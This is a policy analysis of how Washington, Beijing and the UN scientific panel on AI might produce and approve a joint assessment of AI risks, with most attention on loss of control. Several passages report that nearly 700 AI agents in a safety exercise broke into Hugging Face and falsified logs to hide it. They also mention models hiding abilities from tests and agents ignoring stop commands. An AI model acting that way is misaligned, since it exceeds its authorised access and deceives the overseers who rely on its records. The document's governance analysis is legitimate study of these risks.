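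Findings can also reach negotiators without line-by-line approval. A table in a chapter of the 2007 mitigation report set out how developed and developing countries might share emission cuts, the kind of grouping that governments later fought over in Berlin. Hughes describes how the table shaped discussions at that year's climate conference in Bali, although governments eventually rejected the approach. Cutting a finding from a summary makes it less visible and removes governments' endorsement of it, but officials can still find it in the chapters.

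Approval seems to do little harm to statements about how the climate works, and may improve them, but it removes many of the comparisons between groups of states. On AI, a sentence such as "present methods do not reliably keep highly autonomous agents under control" resembles the carbon budget, because accepting it may be burdensome but it assigns no blame. The UN panel's figures for each country's share of computing power resemble the Berlin graphs, because they compare countries.

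The AI sentence would be harder to defend than the carbon budget was, for two reasons. First, fewer governments would be approving it. Among 195 governments, a phrase like "the leading developers" can pass as a general remark, but if only Washington and Beijing are approving the text, each will know that it refers to them. Second, much of the evidence on AI agents is recent and some of it is unpublished, whereas the carbon budget's authors could cite published studies for each sentence. An approval step added to the International AI Safety Report could copy the IPCC's rule that authors judge each change against the chapters, but that rule would protect only statements that the evidence in the chapters could support.

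## A US-China expert group under the Super Intelligence Dialogue

A group of experts answerable only to Washington and Beijing would have to satisfy two governments, compared with 195 for the climate panel. Neither government has announced such a group, but since September 2026 they have had an official forum that could appoint one. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

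### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023, at Woodside, California, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese came from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

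One explanation for what went wrong is that the talks' stated purpose, to discuss "risk and safety", gave neither side a question to answer. This is simpler than the usual explanation, that the two teams did not match. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the talks drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The list of delegations supports only part of this. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with domestic technology or industry, and the two Americans whom Brookings names as heads of their team were a White House special assistant and a State Department official, so both sides apparently sent a mixture.

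Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of these talks as modest. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but that was a promise about their own conduct, and neither side needed evidence about AI to make it. Malay Mail (2026) reported that little further cooperation followed until spring 2026. By January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was calling for a revival of the official talks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

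The revival came when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House made no formal announcement at the time, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more or less confirmed the plan in interviews.

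China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the governments published what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, whose seventh item is an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

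On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned that the two countries' interests and approaches would not always coincide, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and that there was an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The next day Bessent described an understanding on military AI, but VOA pointed out that it was not in any written statement.

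Neither the September list nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen includes a joint assessment, an expert group or an instruction to write anything together. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) summarises the White House fact sheet on the September summit, which has the same two items as the Chinese list. The closest thing to a mandate is an exchange of views on risks, which could end without a written document.

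### The November round and the incident channel

UDN reported in November that the next round would take place on the 27th, again under the trade consultations, and that the two teams were settling the agenda and participants. It is unconfirmed whether the round went ahead, who attended, or whether either government published a result. Reports of a fourth Trump-Xi meeting, expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December, include no AI agenda.

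In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the incident channel was also not yet operating and that senior officials were still contacting one another directly. Such a channel passes on an alert within hours, whereas an assessment takes months. But setting up the channel requires much the same work that an expert group would have to do first.

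Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

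These two triggers would produce very different records. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would clearly cover a break-in like that if it crossed from one country to the other, but Chan's might not, since no hospital closed. An expert group that later used the channel's log as evidence would find many near misses under Triolo's trigger and few under Chan's, even though the agents had behaved identically.

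### Who would sit on it, and what they would be asked

Neither government has published terms for an expert group, so its design has to come from the record and from outside advice. The advisers disagree mainly about what should come first.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a layered arrangement that takes at least one to two years to build. It could include technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight by security and diplomatic officials, and narrow confidence-building steps. The experts VOA interviewed had a smaller first step in mind. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sees the realistic goal as a conversation about how each country views the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them within its own system. Tsinghua CISS, the international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests in a piece on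 military AI that think tanks, scholars and retired officers could keep discussing risk assessment to build an expert consensus that supports official talks later.

The Asia Society's proposed sequence would give an expert group the best access to evidence but would produce nothing for a long time. Bresnick's would start quickly but might never produce a written text. A compromise would be to appoint a temporary group to write a single report while the slower institutions take shape. Its members would lack some of the evidence a permanent body might get, and would have to say so in the report.

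The mandate would need to fit on a page. It would list two or three questions, set a date, bar the group from recommending policy, and commit both governments to publishing the result whatever it contained. The commitment to publish matters most, because without it a government could suppress a report it disliked and would have no need to weaken it. The group could draw its questions from topics Bessent has already raised in public. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he wanted future talks to cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. On the first topic, the group could ask under what conditions operators have failed to stop an AI agent and which safeguards worked.

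Chinese officials might well want to add access to the technology to the group's remit, alongside its dangers, since the agreed phrase is "risks and benefits". There is little public sign of what else they want. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS complains that the United States has been left to shape many of the proposed agenda items.

The lesson usually drawn from the 2024 Geneva talks is that the two sides should send people with matching expertise. Six from each side would be enough if each had a counterpart in the same specialism, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying cyberattacks. Each government could nominate twelve people and let the other choose six, so that each could reject the other's most partisan nominees. This would not help if all twelve were loyalists. Staff of AI companies know the most about the newest systems, but their employers have a stake in the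 findings, so they would be better as witnesses than as authors.

### Two bodies that do not match

The obvious American body to do the work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. The closest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that Chinese organisations launched the same year to represent the country in international work on AI safety. The governments' September texts name neither, so this pairing is an inference.

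The two bodies would be an uneven pair, because CAISI is a government office and the other is an association whose members have other employers. The Asia Society argues that both countries need institutions that can define risk thresholds, evaluate AI systems and speak with enough authority to sustain agreements. CAISI clearly evaluates AI systems, but neither body runs the dialogue, so it is doubtful that either has the authority. CAISI also sits in the department that writes the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so Chinese members might reasonably wonder how far its staff could separate the two jobs.

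A joint secretariat could be small, with a co-chair from each side, a few technical writers and, above all, good translators. Either body could host it, or the two could take turns. The secretariat would hold the master text in both languages, keep every draft and record who had asked for each change. Keeping the drafts costs almost nothing and would let outsiders check whether the text had been watered down.

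### Company evidence and secret material

The group could start with published papers, but the companies that build advanced agents hold much of the evidence on how those agents behave. Neither country's firms will open their systems to a visiting team from the other. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States, so American members might also need a licence before showing Chinese colleagues some technical material.

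More realistically, the group could write one test procedure, and each country could run it on its own companies' models. The teams would share scores and a description of what went wrong, but not the models. This would extend the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects.

Neither side could check the other's scores, but the teams could reduce this problem by also testing a few open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose both teams give the same open model 200 tasks, and the Americans record a success rate of 62% while the Chinese record 48%. If the runs are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the 14-point gap probably reflects a difference in how the teams run the procedure rather than chance. They can find that difference before comparing anything else. Chance could easily explain a 5-point gap. The comparison would not catch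 a government that ran honest tests on open models but misreported the results for its own firms' secret ones.

Secrecy also affects the choice of subject. The Asia Society recommends starting with risks that both sides already recognise, at a minimum cybersecurity and misuse in biology. This makes diplomatic sense, but experts can write least about these subjects. A detailed account of which AI systems find which software flaws would help attackers, and both governments have cyber forces that would rather keep that knowledge secret. Most of what is known about whether an agent obeys a shutdown command comes from laboratory experiments, and describing them does much less harm. Loss of control may therefore be easier to write about, though it may be harder to put on the agenda.

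### Who signs

Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue, so a report from a group under it would presumably go to them. They could publish it without endorsing it, as governments do when they take note of a report. This would be quick and would protect the findings, but it would not count as approval.

If officials had to approve at least a summary, the way the group reported disagreement would matter a good deal. For example, if members were estimating how often a certain test fails to detect that a model is hiding an ability, the Americans might put the figure at 10% to 30% and the Chinese at 20% to 50%. Negotiators would have three obvious ways to combine these estimates. They could print 10% to 50%, which every member could sign but which would give the reader little information. They could print the overlap, 20% to 30%, which would look like a firm joint finding but be more precise than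 either side's estimate. Or they could print both ranges and explain why they differ. Only the third option keeps all the information, but officials may like it least because they will be asked which side is right.

The other safeguard is the climate panel's rule that experts judge whether a proposed wording fits the evidence. This would be harder to enforce in a group of two governments. A member defending a sentence against their own government's objection would have only the other country's experts on their side, and doing so in public could look disloyal. Allowing any member to attach a short signed dissent that neither government could edit would give some protection. The mandate would have to include that right from the start, because officials would be unlikely to grant it once they knew what the dissent said.

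### Words with two meanings

The governments already disagree about what to call the subject. The White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list has only "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Beijing's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of adopting it.

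The two governments launched their dialogue in September under two different names, which hardly matters, but the choice of term would matter in an assessment. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, which does not exist yet, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for the whole field of AI. The sentence "operators can switch off super intelligence" is mostly true in the administration's sense, because operators routinely switch off today's systems. Many researchers would call the same sentence reckless, because in their sense it is a prediction about a system nobody has built.

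"Loss of control" causes more trouble because the words look equivalent in translation. The usual Chinese term is *shīkòng*, an everyday word that can describe a skidding car, an epidemic or someone's temper. English speakers use "out of control" almost as loosely, but safety researchers use "loss of control" more narrowly. At least three meanings could end up under one heading, and the Hugging Face break-in would be classified differently under each.

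| What "loss of control" might mean | Did it happen at Hugging Face? |
|---|---|
| A system does something its operators did not authorise | Yes |
| People cannot direct, correct or shut down the system | Not if OpenAI could still switch the agents off |
| The authorities cannot govern the spread or use of the technology | Open to argument |

The two governments could both sign a statement that no loss of control has occurred, with one using the meaning in the second row of the table and the other the meaning in the third. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official reading about AI *ānquán* risks may reasonably think of foreign interference, while an American reading about AI safety risks thinks of accidents.

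The group could address these difficulties by writing down an observable test for each contested term, for example "operators sent a stop command and the agent was still running ten minutes later", and using the term only when the test is met. The experts would draft in both languages at once, and separate translators would translate each version back into the other language. This would take weeks rather than months. Before the first meeting, Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The list the two sides published afterwards contains no definitions, not even of an incident.

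### Chips at the same table

Washington restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Beijing wants those restrictions eased. Because the AI dialogue runs inside the trade consultations, the officials who would approve a joint finding are also bargaining over tariffs and technology. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rules.

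American commentators disagree about how chip export controls and AI safety talks should interact. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that Triolo criticised a policy memo by the AI company Anthropic for not explaining how closer safety talks could survive a tougher effort to hold China back. He expects publicly describing Chinese progress as a product of theft and loopholes to make technical dialogue harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further and suggests that Washington consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact.

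Mallaby's trade might make sense for a pact, which commits both sides to do something. For an assessment it would be a mistake. In the earlier example, a government's signature on an unwelcome finding moved a reader from 50% to about 91%, because the government would rarely have signed if the finding were false. Now suppose that the same government gets chips for signing, and so signs 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false. The reader should move only from 50% to 67%. The signature has become easier to get and is worth much less. (These numbers are made up too.)

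The pressure could also distort findings in the other direction. Bessent has said that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An American official who holds that view would want a joint report on cyber misuse to single out Chinese models, and a Chinese official would want it to mention the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The report would probably omit both claims, even if they were well supported.

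The controls and the talks have so far continued side by side, which is the best reply to Triolo's worry. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the rules of 16 November, and a Chinese account of closer AI cooperation followed. That offers some reassurance about summits, which both leaders want for other reasons, but less about whether a Chinese ministry would let its experts share test results in a week when Washington had tightened the rules. Moving the group out of the trade consultations would help, as would setting its questions and deadline in advance so that neither side could hold up the work to gain something elsewhere.

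### Two leaders and a calendar

The dialogue depends heavily on the relationship between Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Trump has two years left in office. Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls in the new Congress, which arrives in January, and the trade truce has to be extended by 10 January. The talks that Biden and Xi began at Woodside produced one meeting in Geneva and did not continue under Trump.

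Past talks also give a rough idea of how long this would take. Six months passed between Woodside and Geneva, and about four between the Beijing summit and the first exchange in September 2026. If the leaders agreed to an expert group in Miami, it might first meet four to six months later. Writing the report could take from seven weeks, as at the 1958 conference, to ten months, as with the UN panel. The report would then appear between June 2027 and April 2028, at least nine months before Trump's term ends. If writing began only after the Asia Society's one to two years of institution-building, the report would appear between February 2028 and October 2029, possibly after his term ends.

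Those estimates leave out the time officials would need to approve the text, for which there is no bilateral precedent. They also assume that Trump would agree, and his statements have been mixed. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology almost completely good, but he also said that people have to watch it. He could accept an assessment without contradicting himself, because it would regulate nothing and involve only two countries. The Straits Times reported that Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve AI talks. If so, his willingness would probably shrink as Chinese models caught up, so starting early would matter more than getting the mandate exactly right.

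Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is less hopeful. He told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He may be right about a binding agreement. But a report by twelve people requires less than the incident channel does, since it needs no new law and no one on call at night. The hard part is getting both governments to sign the report, and they could start the work before deciding whether to sign.

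### Everyone else

The most common objection to the arrangement is that two states cannot speak for the rest. China makes a version of it. In late September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance and, in the same answer, asked for the UN to have the central role. Beijing has presented itself as a defender of developing countries on AI, and a text negotiated privately with Washington would be hard to reconcile with that role. The United States also has partners to consider. In the week of the Shenzhen summit it announced an agreement with nine countries, including Britain, Japan and India, to protect AI supply chains, and those governments would want to know what Washington was telling Beijing.

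The assessment would not bind other countries. A Kenyan or Brazilian ministry could read the American and Chinese findings, check them with its own advisers and ignore them if it chose. Findings about whether an agent stops when its operator tells it to would apply in Nairobi as much as in Shanghai. If the United States and China, the two most sceptical readers, had both accepted a text, a smaller country could quote it back to either of them. The group could also send its draft to reviewers from other countries and publish their comments, which would add about two months.

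That reply works only for some subjects. The United States and China have large surveillance systems and most of the world's AI computing power, so they are poorly placed to judge how AI affects people under surveillance or countries that have to rent their computing from abroad. A bilateral group could defend leaving out those subjects if it stayed with technical questions about control. But if it called its work an assessment of AI risk in general, readers in other countries could fairly ask who had decided which risks to include.

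## The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

A UN assessment is less open to the complaint that two countries chose its subjects for everyone else. The General Assembly, where each of 193 member states has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set its subject and appointed its forty members. But governments kept no power over what the panel writes, so it can publish a finding that Washington or Beijing dislikes, and neither has to accept it.

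### The founding resolution

States decided to create the panel in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, and then spent eleven months negotiating its terms. They asked for one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel may add shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It reviews existing research and must stay "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a policy's likely effects but not recommend the policy.

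The resolution's preamble restricts the panel to "the non-military domain", and the panel treats this limit as binding. It has also left out malicious uses of chemistry and biology where they concern the military. Its remit therefore doesn't cover the promise about nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in 2024 or the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026. The panel can still assess whether a civilian AI agent obeys a command to stop.

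The panel has no right to see a company's unpublished tests or incident records. In the report the United Nations published in July, the panel noted that even government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. A bilateral group could see more if Washington and Beijing made their companies cooperate.

Governments have some influence over the panel, but they do not approve the text of its annual report at any stage. They can nominate candidates, and the UN Secretary-General must consider their nominations before he proposes a list of forty for the Assembly to appoint. The co-chairs appear before the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". The panel also presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties that the same resolution created.

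Developing countries and the richer countries of the Global North disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the developing countries' bloc wanted governments to give the panel guidance on its administration and governance, and to have more say in nominating experts. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Rich countries have many AI researchers and could expect some to be chosen anyway, so they had little to lose from a fully independent panel. A country with few researchers has to rely more on its diplomats to ensure that a global assessment covers its circumstances. This explanation is an inference, but it fits Oweke's distinction between trust and scientific credibility. As Oweke describes it, the bloc did not ask for governments to approve the panel's reports sentence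 by sentence.

The two sides did agree on protecting the panel from large technology companies and from UN agencies, which compete for mandates and money. Governments therefore limited the UN to administrative and logistical support.

The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), an earlier negotiating draft, gave the Assembly one exchange a year with the panel, while the final text allows two. The draft encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The final text requires disclosure and adds a limit of two panel members with the same nationality or affiliation. The draft also called for a review of the panel in the Assembly's 2027–28 session, while the final text lets the Assembly decide in that session whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. Governments that wanted to weaken or close the panel could therefore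 try to do so before its members' terms end in February 2029.

Negotiators couldn't agree on detailed rules of procedure for the AI panel, so they left them out and prescribed no method for settling disagreements or reviewing drafts. At the IPCC and IPBES, all the member governments decide such rules together.

### Forty members from 37 countries

Guterres wrote in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the panel's forty members came from more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications. The members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their governments or employers.

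The United States, China and Germany each have two members, the maximum. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), the American members are Vipin Kumar, a University of Minnesota professor who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado linguistics professor. The Chinese members, according to the same report, are Song Haitao, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

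None of the four is known mainly for research on whether people can control advanced AI. Their presence might make a finding on that subject more familiar in Washington or Beijing, but the panel would have to rely on other members' expertise to reach it.

American industry is also better represented than the nationality limit suggests. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company. Both American members come from universities, so those four must have other nationalities. Beijing could reasonably see this as extra American influence, though Washington might not, since the companies' interests often differ from the government's.

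### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly usually appoints people to UN bodies without a vote, but this time the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. States voted on the list as a whole, so they could not reject individual members. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian expert, whom it accused of close links to Russian state institutions.

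Lauren Lovelace, the American diplomat who explained the vote, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would instead support cooperation among "like-minded nations". She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

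Washington objected to who would do the panel's work and under whose authority. Its reasons did not concern the evidence on AI risk, and could not have, because the panel had not yet written anything. China's reasons did not concern the evidence either. Its vote shows that it wanted a UN panel that would help spread the technology, but it might still refuse to sign a sentence about AI systems that people cannot control.

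The American position had hardened since the previous August, when the United States let the UN General Assembly create the panel without a vote. It could have called for one, and it was willing to oppose a measure alone. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

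American opposition to the panel seems more likely to rest on the UN's mandate than on the list of members. In February the American diplomat Lovelace objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that the members mattered. If so, a new selection process might soften the opposition. But Lovelace also said that governing AI was not "a matter for the U.N. to dictate". That complaint applied just as much in August 2025, and no change of members would answer it.

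### A report written in six weeks

The panel first met on 3 March, met in Madrid in April and published its preliminary report on 1 July. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa said that the writing took "about a month and a half" and that the figures ran through May, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, co-chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report.

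Choosing the members took more than half of the ten months between the resolution and the report. No new selection is due before 2029, so the panel could work faster, but its next annual report isn't due until the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The break-in at Hugging Face happened later in July 2026, so unless the panel covers it in a thematic brief, its assessment will come about ten months afterward.

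Ressa said that when the panel's forty scientists have to agree, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim". She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and the result was "the minimum we all agree on". Consensus among scientists can therefore weaken a finding before any government sees it. It probably weakens findings less than consensus among delegates does, because scientists can change one another's minds with evidence and most of them have less to lose from strong wording.

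The panel's written disclaimer describes a looser rule, under which the report represents "a broad consensus" and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Ressa's account and the disclaimer can't both be exactly right. Under the looser rule, both Chinese members or both American members could have disagreed with a sentence without readers knowing. In February, Britain had asked the members to settle how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. A published record of which sentences drew dissent would help any government considering whether to approve a report.

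Ressa also said that national differences had not been the hardest part, and that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. As a co-chair speaking at a launch, she had an incentive to emphasize agreement. Still, the panel's members had less reason to split by nationality than the Geneva scientists of 1959, who were defending figures in a treaty negotiation.

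The panel wrote the whole report in less time than the IPCC gives governments for a single round of comments, and the speed led to errors. According to the executive summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60%, for the United States only and compared with 1940. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". These errors don't affect the findings on control, but they would help anyone who wanted to dismiss the report. Delegates reading the summary line by line would probably have caught the mistake about jobs.

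### "Lacking" or "underdeveloped"

The finding that matters most for this comparison appears in several forms.

| Part of the report | Wording on control |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." |
| Section on AI agents | Present oversight mechanisms "are unable to adequately manage" a growing risk of losing control |
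| Section on security | Keeping agents controllable as their abilities grow is one of several "unsolved problems" |
| Section on governance | Reliable methods for keeping control "remain underdeveloped" |

"Lacking" suggests that no reliable method exists, while "underdeveloped" suggests that some methods exist but are immature. The difference is small, but delegates spend hours on such differences in approval sessions. The summary is also stronger than the governance section, whereas people usually worry that a summary will be weaker than the text it summarizes. Under the IPCC's rule that a summary must be consistent with its chapters, a delegate who wanted a milder sentence could ask for "underdeveloped", which the panel had already used, and that request would be hard to refuse.

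Both versions apply only to "highly autonomous" systems, and the panel gives no measurable threshold for that phrase. A government could accept either version and still say its own companies' systems aren't autonomous enough to be covered. The panel also gives no probability for either, so a reader can't tell whether the members thought the claim nearly certain or merely well supported. The surrounding sentences help a little. In them, the panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence is accumulating of cases where they already don't.

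A thematic brief could settle the wording, but control is not among the subjects the panel listed in July. Those were the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance measures, and uses of AI in fields such as space, law and finance. The list was open-ended, and the panel said it was ready to take on tasks set by member states.

The executive summary's stronger wording, "lacking", is easier to use in a US-China negotiation than the full report's "underdeveloped" because it was available in Chinese from the start. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched its *Preliminary Report*, its website offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. Negotiators would have had to translate "underdeveloped" themselves. A bilateral group would still want to check how the Chinese summary handles "control",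 because *shīkòng* has several meanings.

### A General Assembly resolution

Both governments could approve the panel's findings by supporting an Assembly resolution that takes them up. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, an American-led one in March on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led one in July on building AI capacity in developing countries. Each government co-sponsored the other's text. This is only a partial precedent, because the resolutions set out aims rather than findings and Biden was president at the time, but it shows that the two countries have been able to agree on wording about AI at the UN.

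Whether such a resolution counted as approval would depend on its verbs. Taking note of the report would not be enough. A government could also vote for a resolution that "notes the panel's finding" that reliable methods of control are lacking and still think the finding wrong, because that wording only records what the panel concluded. If the Assembly "recognizes that" reliable methods are lacking, it makes the claim itself, and a government that votes for the resolution has agreed to the claim. Sponsors who need a wide majority will be tempted to use the milder verbs, and journalists will probably report all three wordings as endorsement.

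Diplomats would negotiate the resolution's text, and the panel's members would have no right to reject a misleading version, so a sentence could fall below step 3 of the earlier invented example. The panel publishes first, which partly makes up for this because anyone could compare the resolution with the original and see what had been lost.

The majority rule causes a different problem. The sponsors don't need American support, as the vote of 117 to 2 showed, so they could pass a strong text over Washington's objection. That text would have wide legitimacy but no American approval. To win American support, they would probably have to soften the findings and remove references to the UN's role, and the developing countries that care most about that role might then lose interest.

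The Global Dialogue doesn't solve this, because its rules don't require states to agree on a text. The UN scheduled the first meeting for 6 and 7 July in Geneva, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Under the resolution, the co-chairs choose the main topics and write their own summary. An American or Chinese speech there would have shown the government's attitude without committing it to any agreed text. The second Dialogue comes closer to a negotiation. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, as an input to the review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027–28. But those understandings concern what governments should do about AI, which is the kind of UN work Washington objects to most.

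A resolution would also be slow. If states took as long over it as they did over the panel's terms, a resolution on the May 2027 report would pass in about April 2028. The slower version of a bilateral report would appear at roughly the same time if the leaders agreed to one soon.

### Endorsing one chapter

Washington and Beijing could instead bypass the Assembly and endorse the same chapter of the panel's report, for example in a joint statement after a round of their AI dialogue. They would not have to defend the other chapters or negotiate with 191 other states. Resolution 79/325 does not prevent this, and governments can agree with the panel even though it says it speaks for none of them.

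The chapters are short, usually two to four pages, but they mix findings that one government would object to with findings that neither would. The last column below is a guess.

| Section | Passage | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Rules on liability and incident reporting need to account for who controls an agent | Washington |
| Security | Reliance on foreign software is one reason the Global South is more exposed to AI risks | Possibly both |
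| Human rights | AI surveillance allows monitoring of whole populations and "enhanced societal control" | Beijing |
| Governance | A "United Nations-based platform" is a promising place for talks between AI developers and states | Washington |
| Governance | Nobody can withdraw a powerful open model once its developer has released it | Possibly Beijing, whose companies release many |

The governance section, which has the milder sentence on control, also effectively recommends the UN as a venue, though not explicitly. An American official could not endorse that section without contradicting the February vote. The section on agents would be easier to endorse, though it ends with the panel's view that agentic AI "demands action".

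Passages like these also weaken the panel's claim to be non-prescriptive. Elsewhere the panel writes that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is a recommendation. UN News (2026) reports that at the launch Guterres warned against letting AI advance without shared rules and told governments, "do not wait". He was speaking for himself, but an American official who suspects that the panel exists to promote regulation could quote both him and the report. Approval sessions like the IPCC's would probably have removed such sentences from the report, and in this case that would have improved it.

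A list of sentences would work better than a chapter. The two governments could agree, for example, that the risk of losing control grows as people give agents more freedom, and that present oversight methods can't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities. Or member states could ask the panel for a thematic brief limited to those questions, with no discussion of who should govern AI. The panel wrote its full report in about six weeks, so a ten-page brief might take two or three months, including outside comments. Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, which is a reason to include outside comments. Someone would also have to request the brief, and Washington is unlikely to do so.

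### Beijing's two venues

China is much more comfortable with the UN than the United States is. It voted for the panel, belongs to the negotiating group that pressed for a larger government role, and wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Chinese academics also paid attention to the July report. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), published five days after the launch, calls the panel a "high-level collaboration mechanism", though Beijing may not share that view.

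China has also promoted its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and Beijing wanted to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries, in line with what China asked of the UN panel seven months later. It could in principle commission an assessment, though it would not itself be a scientific panel.

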